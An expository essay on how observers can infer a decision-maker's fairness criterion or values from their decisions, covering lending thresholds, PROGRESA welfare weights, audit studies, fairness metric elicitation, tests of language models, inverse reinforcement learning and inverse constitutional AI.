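Researchers who want to detect unfair treatment often don't need to separate mistakes from preferences. Gaebler and Goel define discrimination by people's true risks, so by their definition the mistaken bank discriminates, though unintentionally. Arnold and colleagues count both racial preferences and mistaken stereotypes as racial bias, citing work by Bohren and others on inaccurate beliefs. Both definitions make sense if the concern is what happens to applicants. They are less useful for finding out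 what a decision-maker values, because somebody who copied the mistaken bank's thresholds would copy its errors.

The difference also affects how the decision-maker is likely to respond to new evidence. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of a manager who does not hire a young woman as a deputy. The manager may prefer to work with men, or may think that she is likely to leave and start a family. Evidence about how long women stay in the job could change the decision if it rests on that belief, but should make no difference if it rests on a preference for men.

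Some mistakes can be detected from the decisions. Kasy notes that an employer who rejects some applicants while hiring others with lower expected productivity is not maximising profit. If this happens within a single group, a preference between groups can't explain it, so the employer is probably misjudging people or cares about something besides productivity. But a bank that underestimates everyone in Group 1 by the same amount still ranks them correctly relative to each other, so this check would miss its mistake.

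### What PROGRESA's officials may have expected

Beliefs about benefits matter as much as beliefs about risk. PROGRESA, the Mexican anti-poverty programme, favoured indigenous households. But when Björkegren and colleagues accounted for how much households would benefit, the programme's ranking implied an 11.7% lower weight for indigenous households.

The data on benefits came from the programme's first years, when it ran as an experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the rest in 2000. The researchers compared the two groups to estimate how much different kinds of household gained, then looked for the welfare weights that best explained the ranking of 6,642 households with children.

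If the analyst ignores differences in benefits, indigenous households seem to have 47% more priority than similar households. Accounting for those differences changes the estimate to 11.7% less priority, and this reversal comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about benefits. The second estimate is also quite uncertain, since its reported standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 19% less.

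Officials probably did not have the lower weight in mind. They ranked households using a formula that predicted poverty from household characteristics and did not include estimates of who would gain most. If they expected every household to benefit equally, their decisions fit a preference *for* indigenous households. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs about benefits could make the implied weights differ from the officials' own. They suggest that officials who saw the results could change the policy to match what they wanted.

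The method has three other limitations that the researchers point out:

- It assumes that officials place no value on any outcome the analyst leaves out.
- It needs experimental data on every kind of household, including those that the policy excludes.
- It needs enough data to estimate both the benefits and the weights.

Even data from thousands of households revealed little about how the policy valued health and schooling. The best estimate was that the policy placed a slightly negative value on preventing a child's sick day, though the margin of error included more sensible values. After the government introduced a new scoring formula in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households became about the same as for others. This change could reflect new priorities or just a different way of predicting poverty.

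### One principle, different criteria

So far the observer has at least been able to treat the recorded outcome as the one that matters. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker would like to know from what anyone can measure. A university might care about applicants' perseverance, for instance, but have only their answers to a questionnaire. How the two are related is a matter of belief, and Friedler and his co-authors describe two opposing worldviews:

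- **What you see is what you get:** the measurements accurately reflect what matters.
- **We're all equal:** the groups do not differ in what matters, so any gap in the measurements comes from the way people were measured or treated.

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, show that these beliefs can lead people with the same principle to different fairness criteria. Let Y′ be what truly matters, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, and let Y be what the records show, such as whether police arrest the defendant again. D = 1 means that a judge detains the defendant. The principle is that the gap in decisions should be no larger than the gap in what truly matters:

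|P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)| ≤ |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0)|

If the groups are equal in what matters, the right-hand side is zero, so the principle requires demographic parity. If the records are accurate, the right-hand side is the difference in recorded base rates. Equalized odds always satisfies the principle in that case, because the gap in decisions is then that difference times (TPR − FPR), and TPR − FPR can't exceed 1.

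Other policies can satisfy it too. Yeom and Tschantz favour equalized odds in this case because it also permits perfectly accurate decisions. Demographic parity permits them only if the groups' true rates are equal. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, demographic parity limits accuracy averaged across the two groups to 95%. Predictive parity fails because it can allow a gap in decisions of nearly 100 percentage points, whatever the recorded base rates are.

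Suppose two judges, Adams and Brown, both accept this principle. The records show that police rearrest 50% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 0. Adams trusts the records and follows equalized odds. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, Adams detains 50% of Group 1 and 44% of Group 0. Brown thinks that both groups commit crimes at the same rate and that police just arrest Group 1 more often, so Brown detains the same share of each. The judges disagree about policing, but an observer might conclude that they have different ideas of fairness.

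The observer can't settle that disagreement with more court records, because the records don't show crimes that nobody detected. Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to hold exactly, and propose a family of intermediate ones, each with a different degree of bias in the records.

People can also follow the same criterion for different reasons. A third judge, Clark, trusts the arrest records but wants equal detention rates to make up for past injustice. Clark and Brown might make identical decisions for years. If a new study convinced Brown that the records were accurate, Brown would switch to equalized odds, but Clark would keep aiming for equal detention rates.

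## What well-chosen test cases can reveal

Brown and Clark, the two judges who detained equal shares of each group, were hard to tell apart because an outsider could not see that they disagreed about the arrest records. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing the cases and stating the facts. The experimenter can also choose cases where the criteria conflict, instead of waiting for a change in base rates to produce them.

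Choosing the cases also reduces the number of decisions an observer needs. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, the observer needed 74 decisions to place a bank's threshold within 0.05, but would need only four if they could choose the applicants. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. The bank refuses an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying and approves one with a 75% chance, so the observer next tries 62.5%, which the bank approves, and then 56.25%, which it refuses. The threshold must lie between 0.5625 and 0.625, and the midpoint of that range is off by at most about 0.03. This only works if the bank is consistent, because one careless decision would make the observer search the wrong range.

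### Options on which the criteria conflict

Suppose a university has ten applicants from each of two groups. Six applicants are qualified in Group 1 and three in Group 0. An experimenter offers the university three lists of people to admit.

| | Option P | Option Q | Option R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from Group 1 | 4 qualified, 1 unqualified | 4 qualified | 6 qualified |
| Admitted from Group 0 | 2 qualified, 3 unqualified | 2 qualified | 1 qualified |
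| Selection rates (Group 1, Group 0) | 50%, 50% | 40%, 20% | 60%, 10% |
| True positive rates | 67%, 67% | 67%, 67% | 100%, 33% |
| False positive rates | 25%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qualified among those admitted | 80%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Errors | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Option P satisfies demographic parity but not equalized odds. Option Q satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, which are compatible here because the university admits nobody unqualified. Option R satisfies only predictive parity.

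If the university picks P, it makes four more errors than it would under Q. Equal opportunity can't explain that choice, because Q satisfies it too, so the university probably wants equal selection rates. Picking R is much less informative, because R has the fewest errors and a university that cared only about accuracy would choose it. Predictive parity is no reason to prefer R to Q.

A better test holds accuracy fixed. Suppose the university has six places and can fill them with three qualified people from each group, with four from Group 1 and two from Group 0, or with five and one. Every split leaves out three qualified people and admits nobody unqualified, so the number and type of errors stay the same. Predictive parity holds each time. Only the three–three split satisfies demographic parity, and only the four–two split satisfies equalized odds. A university that chose five and one would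 be following neither, and might favour Group 1.

To make equalized odds conflict with predictive parity, the experimenter has to include some mistaken admissions. Suppose each group has 20 people, with 12 qualified in Group 1 and 4 in Group 0.

| | Option S | Option T |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from Group 1 | 9 qualified, 2 unqualified | 8 qualified, 4 unqualified |
| Admitted from Group 0 | 3 qualified, 4 unqualified | 4 qualified, 2 unqualified |
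| True positive rates | 75%, 75% | 67%, 100% |
| False positive rates | 25%, 25% | 50%, 13% |
| Qualified among those admitted | 82%, 43% | 67%, 67% |

Both options admit 12 qualified and 6 unqualified people, but S satisfies equalized odds and T satisfies predictive parity. One answer is weak evidence, since someone might choose three and three because it looks tidy. The experimenter needs several questions with different numbers, and it helps to choose each one based on the earlier answers.

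### An adaptive experiment

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, ran an experiment of this kind with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw up to 20 tests. Each test showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten invented people, along with predictions about them from two equally accurate algorithms. The participant had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory and explain why.

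The researchers considered four criteria: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, so equalising it amounts to predictive parity. The researchers assumed that people usually, but not always, object to the algorithm that is more unequal by their own criterion. Their computer program started each criterion at a probability of 25% and updated the probabilities after every answer. For example, if a follower of demographic parity has a 70% chance of giving a particular answer and a follower of any other criterion has a 40% chance, that answer raises the probability of demographic parity to 37%. The program then chose, from 9,262 possible tests, the one that should best distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. In simulations, about 20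 tests chosen this way were enough to identify a participant's criterion, whereas tests in random order took at least 600.

A hundred people did the tests for an algorithm that predicts crime, and a hundred for one that predicts skin cancer. The table shows the share of participants whom the program matched to each criterion with a probability above 80%.

| | Demographic parity | Equal overall error rates | Equal false discovery rates | Equal false negative rates | No match |
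|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Srivastava and her co-authors had not expected this result. They had preregistered predictions that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Because accuracy was the same within each test, a preference for accuracy cannot explain the result. However, demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to apply, because participants can ignore the true outcomes and look only at whom the algorithm flagged. One participant, for example, complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". To see whether effort mattered, the researchers tried a version that calculated and displayed the disparity under each criterion. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only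 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers count both results as support, but 9 of 20 is less than half, and the samples are too small to be conclusive.

The results also depend on which criteria are on the list. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 participants, leaving out demographic parity and adding two other criteria, the program could not confidently match about half of them to any criterion. In the crime scenario, it matched 32% to equal false positive rates. If these people resembled the earlier participants, most of them would have matched demographic parity had it been on the list. The results of FairIRL, which learns weights from demonstrations, also depend on the criteria it is given. Srivastava and her colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saxena and others that offered people three notions of fairness in lending, not including demographic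 parity. People preferred to set each applicant's chance of approval in proportion to the chance that the applicant was the best choice, which is closer to calibration.

Calling an algorithm discriminatory is also different from refusing to use it. In a separate survey, people chose between an algorithm that was 94% accurate overall but ten percentage points less accurate for women than for men, one that was 86% accurate for both, and one in between. They gave more weight to overall accuracy when the stakes were high, as with skin cancer or prison sentences, than when they were low, as with flu or bail. So someone who considers unequal rates discriminatory might still choose the more accurate algorithm when the stakes are high.

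*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to the experiment's assumption that ordinary people are good judges of what is fair. The objection matters if we use the results to decide how algorithms should behave, but not if we only want to know which criterion people apply.

### Learning weights from comparisons

An experimenter can also look for a mixture of aims. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, describe how to do this by asking someone to choose repeatedly between two classifiers, given each classifier's error rates for each group. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, they assume that the person wants to minimise

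(1 − λ) × (a1 × FNR + a2 × FPR) + λ × (b1 × gap in FNR + b2 × gap in FPR)

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The a weights reflect how bad each kind of error is, the b weights reflect how bad each gap between the groups is, and λ reflects how much fairness matters compared with accuracy. A person who follows equal opportunity has b2 = 0, while one who follows equalized odds gives weight to both gaps.

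The method finds these numbers in three stages:

1. The person compares classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups. There are no gaps, so the answers depend only on the a weights.
2. The person compares classifiers that treat everyone in one group alike, for instance by approving them all, and vary in how they treat the other group. It is then obvious which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values disappear from the formula and the b weights are easier to find.
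3. A search like the one for the bank's threshold finds λ.

The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, but only with the logarithm of the precision required. With the tolerance of 0.001 that Hiranandani and colleagues use in their simulations, their formulas give about 550 comparisons for two groups and two outcomes, and about 68,000 for five groups and five outcomes. Loosening the tolerance to 0.05 would still leave about 260 comparisons for two groups and two outcomes. The method works even if the decision-maker sometimes answers wrongly when two classifiers are almost equally good. It closely recovered the weights of simulated decision-makers, but few people would answer hundreds of such questions carefully.

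The formula covers only gaps in error rates. Demographic parity and predictive parity do not fit it, so the method would return misleading weights for someone who followed either one. The method could still distinguish equal opportunity from equalized odds, which is difficult with ordinary records.

Laidlaw and Russell raise the more basic objection that people may find it hard to evaluate such comparisons in the abstract. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they read about risks than when they learn about them from experience. A loan officer who has never approved everybody in one group might have no settled view about a classifier that does. Memarrast and colleagues also doubt that people can accurately specify the trade-offs they want, which is one reason their program learns from decisions.

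A small study in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) tried a simpler version with ten people. It estimated how each participant weighed true positives against true negatives, then used those weights to predict their answers to fifteen further comparisons. For nine of the ten, more than 85% of the predictions were right. This shows that people's answers are fairly consistent with each other, but they might not decide real cases the same way, and the estimated weights did not include any gap between groups.

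### Changing only the name

In an audit experiment, the decision-maker handles test cases as part of ordinary work, without knowing they are tests. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name. Employers invited 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names to interview and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

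Because the names were assigned at random, a rule that ignores race would have produced equal rates on average. The gap therefore shows that some employers used race, or something else they inferred from the name. The table lists several rules that could lead an employer to do so.

| What the employer does | Effect of switching only the name |
|---|---|
| Applies one standard and ignores race | None |
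| Uses race to predict who will work well | Favours the group with better predicted performance |
| Interviews the same share of each group | Favours the group whose other applicants have weaker résumés |
| Gives each group a fixed share of interviews | Favours the group with fewer applicants relative to its share |
| Dislikes one group | Favours the other group |

The fixed-share rule can look like prejudice. Suppose an employer wants to give ten interviews to each group and receives 100 applications from white people and 200 from Black people. A white applicant then has a 10% chance of an interview, and a Black applicant has a 5% chance. An employer that follows demographic parity can also produce a gap. If it interviews the best tenth of each group and its other Black applicants have excellent résumés, the same résumé might get an interview under a white name but not under a Black one.

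Bertrand and Mullainathan considered such rules and thought them unlikely. The gap was much the same across occupations, even though the share of Black applicants varies a lot. Under such a rule, an employer with a surplus of Black applicants should be especially choosy among them, so a stronger résumé should help Black applicants more. Instead, it raised the interview rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names and only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. The researchers also checked whether employers were reacting to social class. Within each race and sex, names more common among children of educated mothers did not receive more invitations.

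So the experiment rules out race-blind selection and gives some evidence against quotas, but it does not identify what employers were aiming for. It also reveals very little about any one employer, because 83% of employers invited none of the applicants. To identify a single employer's criterion, an experimenter would have to send that employer many more résumés and know who else had applied.

### Estimating which decisions applicants deserved

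Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, use the same data to estimate which applicants deserved an interview. Their "desert decision" is the one a person ought to receive in view of their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody can observe it, so they make three assumptions:

- Whether someone deserves an interview does not depend on race, given the rest of the résumé.
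- Employers never give undeserved interviews to applicants with Black names and never refuse deserved ones to applicants with white names.
- The quality of a résumé, as the experimenters graded it, affects whether the applicant deserves an interview but not how likely an employer is to be unfair.

Let t be the share of applicants who deserve an interview, α the share of deserving applicants with Black names whom employers refuse, and β the share of undeserving applicants with white names whom employers invite. Then

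interview rate for Black names = t × (1 − α)

interview rate for white names = t + (1 − t) × β

Stronger and weaker résumés have different values of t but share α and β. This gives four equations with four unknowns, so an analyst can solve them. Zhang and colleagues do this while accounting for details such as experience, education and occupation.

They estimate that 1.6% of all decisions differed from the deserved one (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 2.4%). But this figure follows almost directly from the gap in interview rates. Under the first two assumptions, the interviews that Black-named applicants unfairly lose and those that white-named applicants unfairly gain must add up to the full 3.2-point gap, whatever t is. Each group of applicants is half the sample, so the share of all decisions is half of 3.2%, or 1.6%.

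More ambitiously, Zhang and his co-authors estimate who was treated unfairly. They find almost no undeserved interviews for white names, but they identify a cluster of between 100 and 200 applicants, nearly all seeking jobs as sales representatives, for whom α is about 60%. This result relies heavily on the assumption about résumé quality, which does not fit well with the original finding that a better résumé helped white applicants more. If β is zero, the raw interview rates imply that α is 27% for weaker résumés and 38% for stronger ones, when it should be the same for both. Solving the equations with the raw rates gives a β of about −19%, which is impossible. Random variation could explain both problems, and Zhang and his co-authors avoid impossible values by allowing only valid probabilities. They report that mild violations of their assumptions make little difference, but that severe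 ones can change the results substantially.

The method cannot reveal which fairness criterion employers follow, because it starts from a view of what fairness requires. An employer who lowered the hiring standard for Black applicants to achieve demographic parity would count as unfair. An analyst who approves of such a policy can include it in the definition of desert, but has to specify how much extra help is legitimate.

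### Testing language models

Experimenters can give a language model as many test cases as they like. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used test cases to find out which criterion best explains language models' judgments about dividing goods. In each case, four pirates share ten items of treasure. The model plays one of the pirates and is told how much it values each item and what it has received. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases.

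The criteria in this study concern individuals, not groups. A division is proportional if each of the four pirates values their own share at a quarter or more of the total. It is envy-free if no pirate would prefer another's share. The study also included weaker versions of both criteria, because indivisible items often cannot be divided exactly fairly.

When models could see everyone's share, most accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and accepted all other divisions less often. But the criterion they used changed with the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models, using another model to label the main criterion in each answer. When a model saw only its own share and was asked whether it was acceptable, it relied on proportionality in at least 75% of cases. When it also knew the other pirates' shares and how they valued them, it mostly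 checked for envy. When asked whether it wanted to swap shares with another pirate, it usually considered only its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

People's answers depended on the question too. They judged 73% of shares acceptable when asked directly, but declined to swap only 31% of the time. By contrast, replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees made little difference to the models. Han and his co-authors conclude that the two questions pose different decision problems rather than one problem in different words. An experimenter who finds a criterion with one kind of question therefore can't assume that it governs decisions of another kind.

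Other work on language models starts with a criterion and measures or enforces it. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) chooses equalized odds and equal opportunity, and tries to reduce gaps in them by giving less weight to biased reasoning. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts a model's predictions to meet whichever of several group criteria the user selects. Measuring such gaps shows how far a model is from a criterion, but not whether it would give up anything to get closer. An experimenter could test this by having a model choose among the three ways of filling six university places, and checking whether it makes the same choice when it picks the students one at a time.

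## Learning a principle from demonstrations that fit several

A program that learns from past decisions usually can't choose its test cases, and several criteria may fit the ones it has. The choice between those criteria matters once the population changes, as it does with the weights that FairIRL learns.

### A change in the base rate

Suppose half of the applicants in each group would repay a loan, and a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The bank then approves 500 of every thousand applicants in each group, and its decisions satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

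Several programs learn from these decisions and then make loans in a place where only 30% of Group 0 would repay, while Group 1 is the same as before. A program that inferred equalized odds keeps the true and false positive rates at 80% and 20%, so out of every thousand people in Group 0 it approves

0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 700 = 380

A program that inferred demographic parity matches Group 1's approval rate, so it approves 500 people, 120 more than the first program. Because the first program already funds 240 of the 300 people who would repay, at most 60 of the extra 120 would repay.

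If repayers' and defaulters' financial records follow normal distributions with the same spread, and these distributions don't change with the base rate, a bank that cared only about accuracy would also have made the original decisions.

| What the program inferred | Approved per 1,000 in Group 0 | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 500 | 268 |
| Equalized odds | 380 | 240 |
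| Equal opportunity | 380 | 240 |
| Accuracy only | 252 | 190 |
| Predictive parity | 205 | 164 |

Confusing equalized odds with equal opportunity causes no mistakes here, but a program that confuses predictive parity with demographic parity approves more than twice as many people as it should. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that ambiguity is harmless if every explanation that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity seems to have done little harm in FairIRL's Mississippi test.

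### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning represents an aim as a reward, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. At the extreme, every policy is optimal under a reward that is the same whatever the agent does.

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward would leave the data the same, even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator always takes a best action, the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions best. One such change, called potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each situation s. The reward R for moving from s to s′ becomes

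R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. Whatever the agent gains by entering a situation, it gives back on leaving. All courses of action from the same starting point therefore change in value by the same amount, and the best one stays the best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for one common model of slightly random behaviour, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in a fixed environment, apart from the rewards for things that never happen.

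Potential shaping is harmless even in a new environment, but other changes to the reward are not. If 80% of one kind of applicant repay, a reward of 1 for each repaid loan and −1 for each default has an expected value of 0.6 per loan, and so does a reward of 0 for each repaid loan and 3 for each default. If the share who repay falls to 50%, a loan is worth 0 under the first reward and 1.5 under the second, so a program with the second reward would value loans more highly as the risk rose. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an environment's probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data can have any expected value in the situations affected. This result applies only if the reward can depend on what happens after the action, as a lender's surely does. We know that no bank wants defaults, but the program would have to get that information from a source other than the data.

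Inconsistent choices can narrow the possibilities. In a widely used model, a person choosing between options worth G1 and G2 picks the second with probability

e^(βG2) / (e^(βG1) + e^(βG2))

where β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 1, they pick an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. An observer can therefore learn how much better one option is, whereas a person who never slipped would reveal only the order. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula.

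### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A program could try choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails when the decision-maker may be irrational. They divide an explanation into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into conduct, including biases and mistakes. With a suitable planner, any reward can explain any policy. For a bank, three of the possible explanations are:

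- The bank wants nothing, and its planner produces these decisions whatever the reward is.
- The bank wants to make exactly the decisions it makes, and it succeeds.
- The bank wants to avoid exactly those decisions, and it always does what it wants least.

These explanations are absurd but simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

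1. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, and this takes only a few extra instructions. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Starting from the policy, a few extra instructions are enough to write down any of the three absurd explanations.
3. Each of them is therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't show whether a bank wants equal approval rates or wants to avoid them.

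Simplicity favours the absurd explanations only if the reasonable one is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would be very detailed, including, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate and for wine. Which explanation is shortest also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language that makes the reasonable explanation the shortest. The argument about reversed rewards is stronger because it doesn't need the conjecture.

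This ambiguity doesn't matter to a program that only copies the bank, because every explanation produces the same policy. But a program that tries to do better than the bank by maximising the reward it has inferred may do badly if that reward is wrong. It also can't easily limit its loss. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the program doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong one loses 2 compared with choosing the right one. Tossing a coin gives the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the program does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

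They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

### Several environments and imperfect demonstrators

More varied demonstrations help with the ordinary kind of ambiguity. Suppose the records also covered a population in which 30% of Group 0 would repay, and the bank approved 380 people per thousand. Demographic parity, predictive parity and accuracy would no longer fit the bank's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment would reveal its reward, except for the scale. But this does not work if the agent's rationality is unknown, because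 a suitable planner can explain the new decisions too, for example as those of a bank that wanted to approve 500 people but was too cautious to do so.

An observer therefore has to assume something about the demonstrators' competence, but need not assume they are perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. Each demonstrator's behavior then rules out some rewards, and the rewards that remain after considering every demonstrator form the "feasible reward set".

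For example, suppose two banks share the aim

w × accuracy + (1 − w) × parity

where parity is 1 minus the gap in approval rates. The first bank scores 0.80 on accuracy and 0.98 on parity. The second scores 0.86 and 0.80, and each could have made the other's decisions. If both banks chose the better option, the two options must be equally good, so w is 0.75. If each bank may have fallen short by up to 0.03, w can be anything from 0.625 to 0.875. Another demonstrator can only shrink this range or leave it unchanged.

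The most precise source can be less useful than the others. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives an example with three doctors. The first doctor's records show that a treatment's survival rate is between 40% and 70%, the second's between 20% and 60%, and the third's between 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, the second and third ranges are enough to place it between 50% and 60%, so the first range adds nothing even though it is the narrowest.

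Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators can reveal the right rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their decisions rule out enough of the wrong rewards. They tested this in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best route fell short of the highest score possible under the recovered reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that treats frequent behaviour as a sign of high reward, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on all five demonstrators' answers ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators.

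This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is learnable from irrational agents. A small enough limit on mistakes excludes the reversed reward, because the demonstrators would score terribly on that reward. But the limit has to come from outside the data, so it is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. A limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward. No limit excludes a reward that is the same for every action, because no action is a mistake under it. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the researchers already consider bad.

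### Acting on the whole set

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations and act as if it were the true one. They propose keeping every reward that fits and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the lending example, if the demonstrations fit both demographic parity and equalized odds, the program would approve 440 people. That number would be off by 60 whichever criterion was right, whereas following just one criterion could result in an error of 120.

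Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated driver called Alice, who likes some roadside objects more than others. The program has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true value is 0.39. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could give an answer that is wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback doesn't show which way Alice prefers to steer. Calculating the range is useful partly because it shows that the program needs more information.

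Another option is the centre of the set, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses. But an average depends on how one counts the possibilities. In the lending table, the average number of approvals is 343 if equalized odds and equal opportunity count as two aims, and 334 if they count as one.

Manski, an economist, studies the same problem as partial identification, where the data and credible assumptions narrow an answer to a range. He rejects picking the simplest theory that fits, because he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible. He describes rules for making decisions when only a range is known, and two of them can lead to opposite decisions.

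Suppose the value of Policy A is between 50 and 100, and the value of Policy B is between 60 and 70. The maximin rule looks at the worst case and chooses B, because 60 is more than 50. The minimax-regret rule looks at how much better the other policy might have been. Someone who chooses A could miss out on at most 70 − 50 = 20, and someone who chooses B could miss out on at most 100 − 60 = 40, so this rule chooses A. If it's possible to use both policies, minimax regret applies B to

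20 / (20 + 40) = 1/3

of the population and A to the rest, which reduces the greatest possible regret to about 13.

Such compromises are less attractive when the uncertainty is about fairness. A bank that used both policies would treat similar applicants differently, and a bank that approved 440 people would satisfy neither demographic parity nor equalized odds. The rules also require a way to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. If each missing approval under demographic parity is twice as bad as each surplus approval under equalized odds, the best compromise moves from 440 approvals to 460. The demonstrations can't show how to weigh the errors, because both criteria fit them perfectly.

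Asking the decision-maker, when they are available, is usually better. Asking how many people in Group 0 to approve when 30% would repay could distinguish between all the aims in the lending table except equalized odds and equal opportunity. The decision-maker might act differently in practice, but their answer would at least concern the case the program must handle.

### Extracting principles in words

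A decision-maker's stated reasons can also help identify the criterion. If a bank's lending manual calls for equal approval rates, that is evidence for demographic parity even when the bank's decisions fit every criterion. But many datasets record choices without reasons, including the choices between two responses that developers often use to train language models. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover principles from such choices. Their method reverses constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

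A language model first proposes principles that could explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then judges which response each principle favours in each comparison, and the program keeps the principles that best match people's choices. As a test, a model uses this final set of principles, called a constitution, to predict the original choices.

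When Findeis and colleagues created data from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often produced principles close to those rules. Real choices were harder to interpret. Some constitutions favored wordy or redundant responses, though the people who made the choices probably weren't consciously doing so. The researchers acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the data equally well, and that they can't show that anyone used the principles they found. If thorough answers tend to be long, "choose the thorough answer" and "choose the long answer" will both fit the data, but they can favor different answers once a model starts padding.

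In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used two language models to extract constitutions from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots. One constitution predicted 65.7% of new choices and the other 66.0%, but their principles were very different. The first favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern and paid attention to relationships. The second favoured responses that invited users to say more or gave practical advice, for instance on managing cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies were close, so the example shows that such ties happen but not how often. The two constitutions' predictions may also differ, since two constitutions that are each right about 66% of the time could disagree on as many as 68% of the choices.

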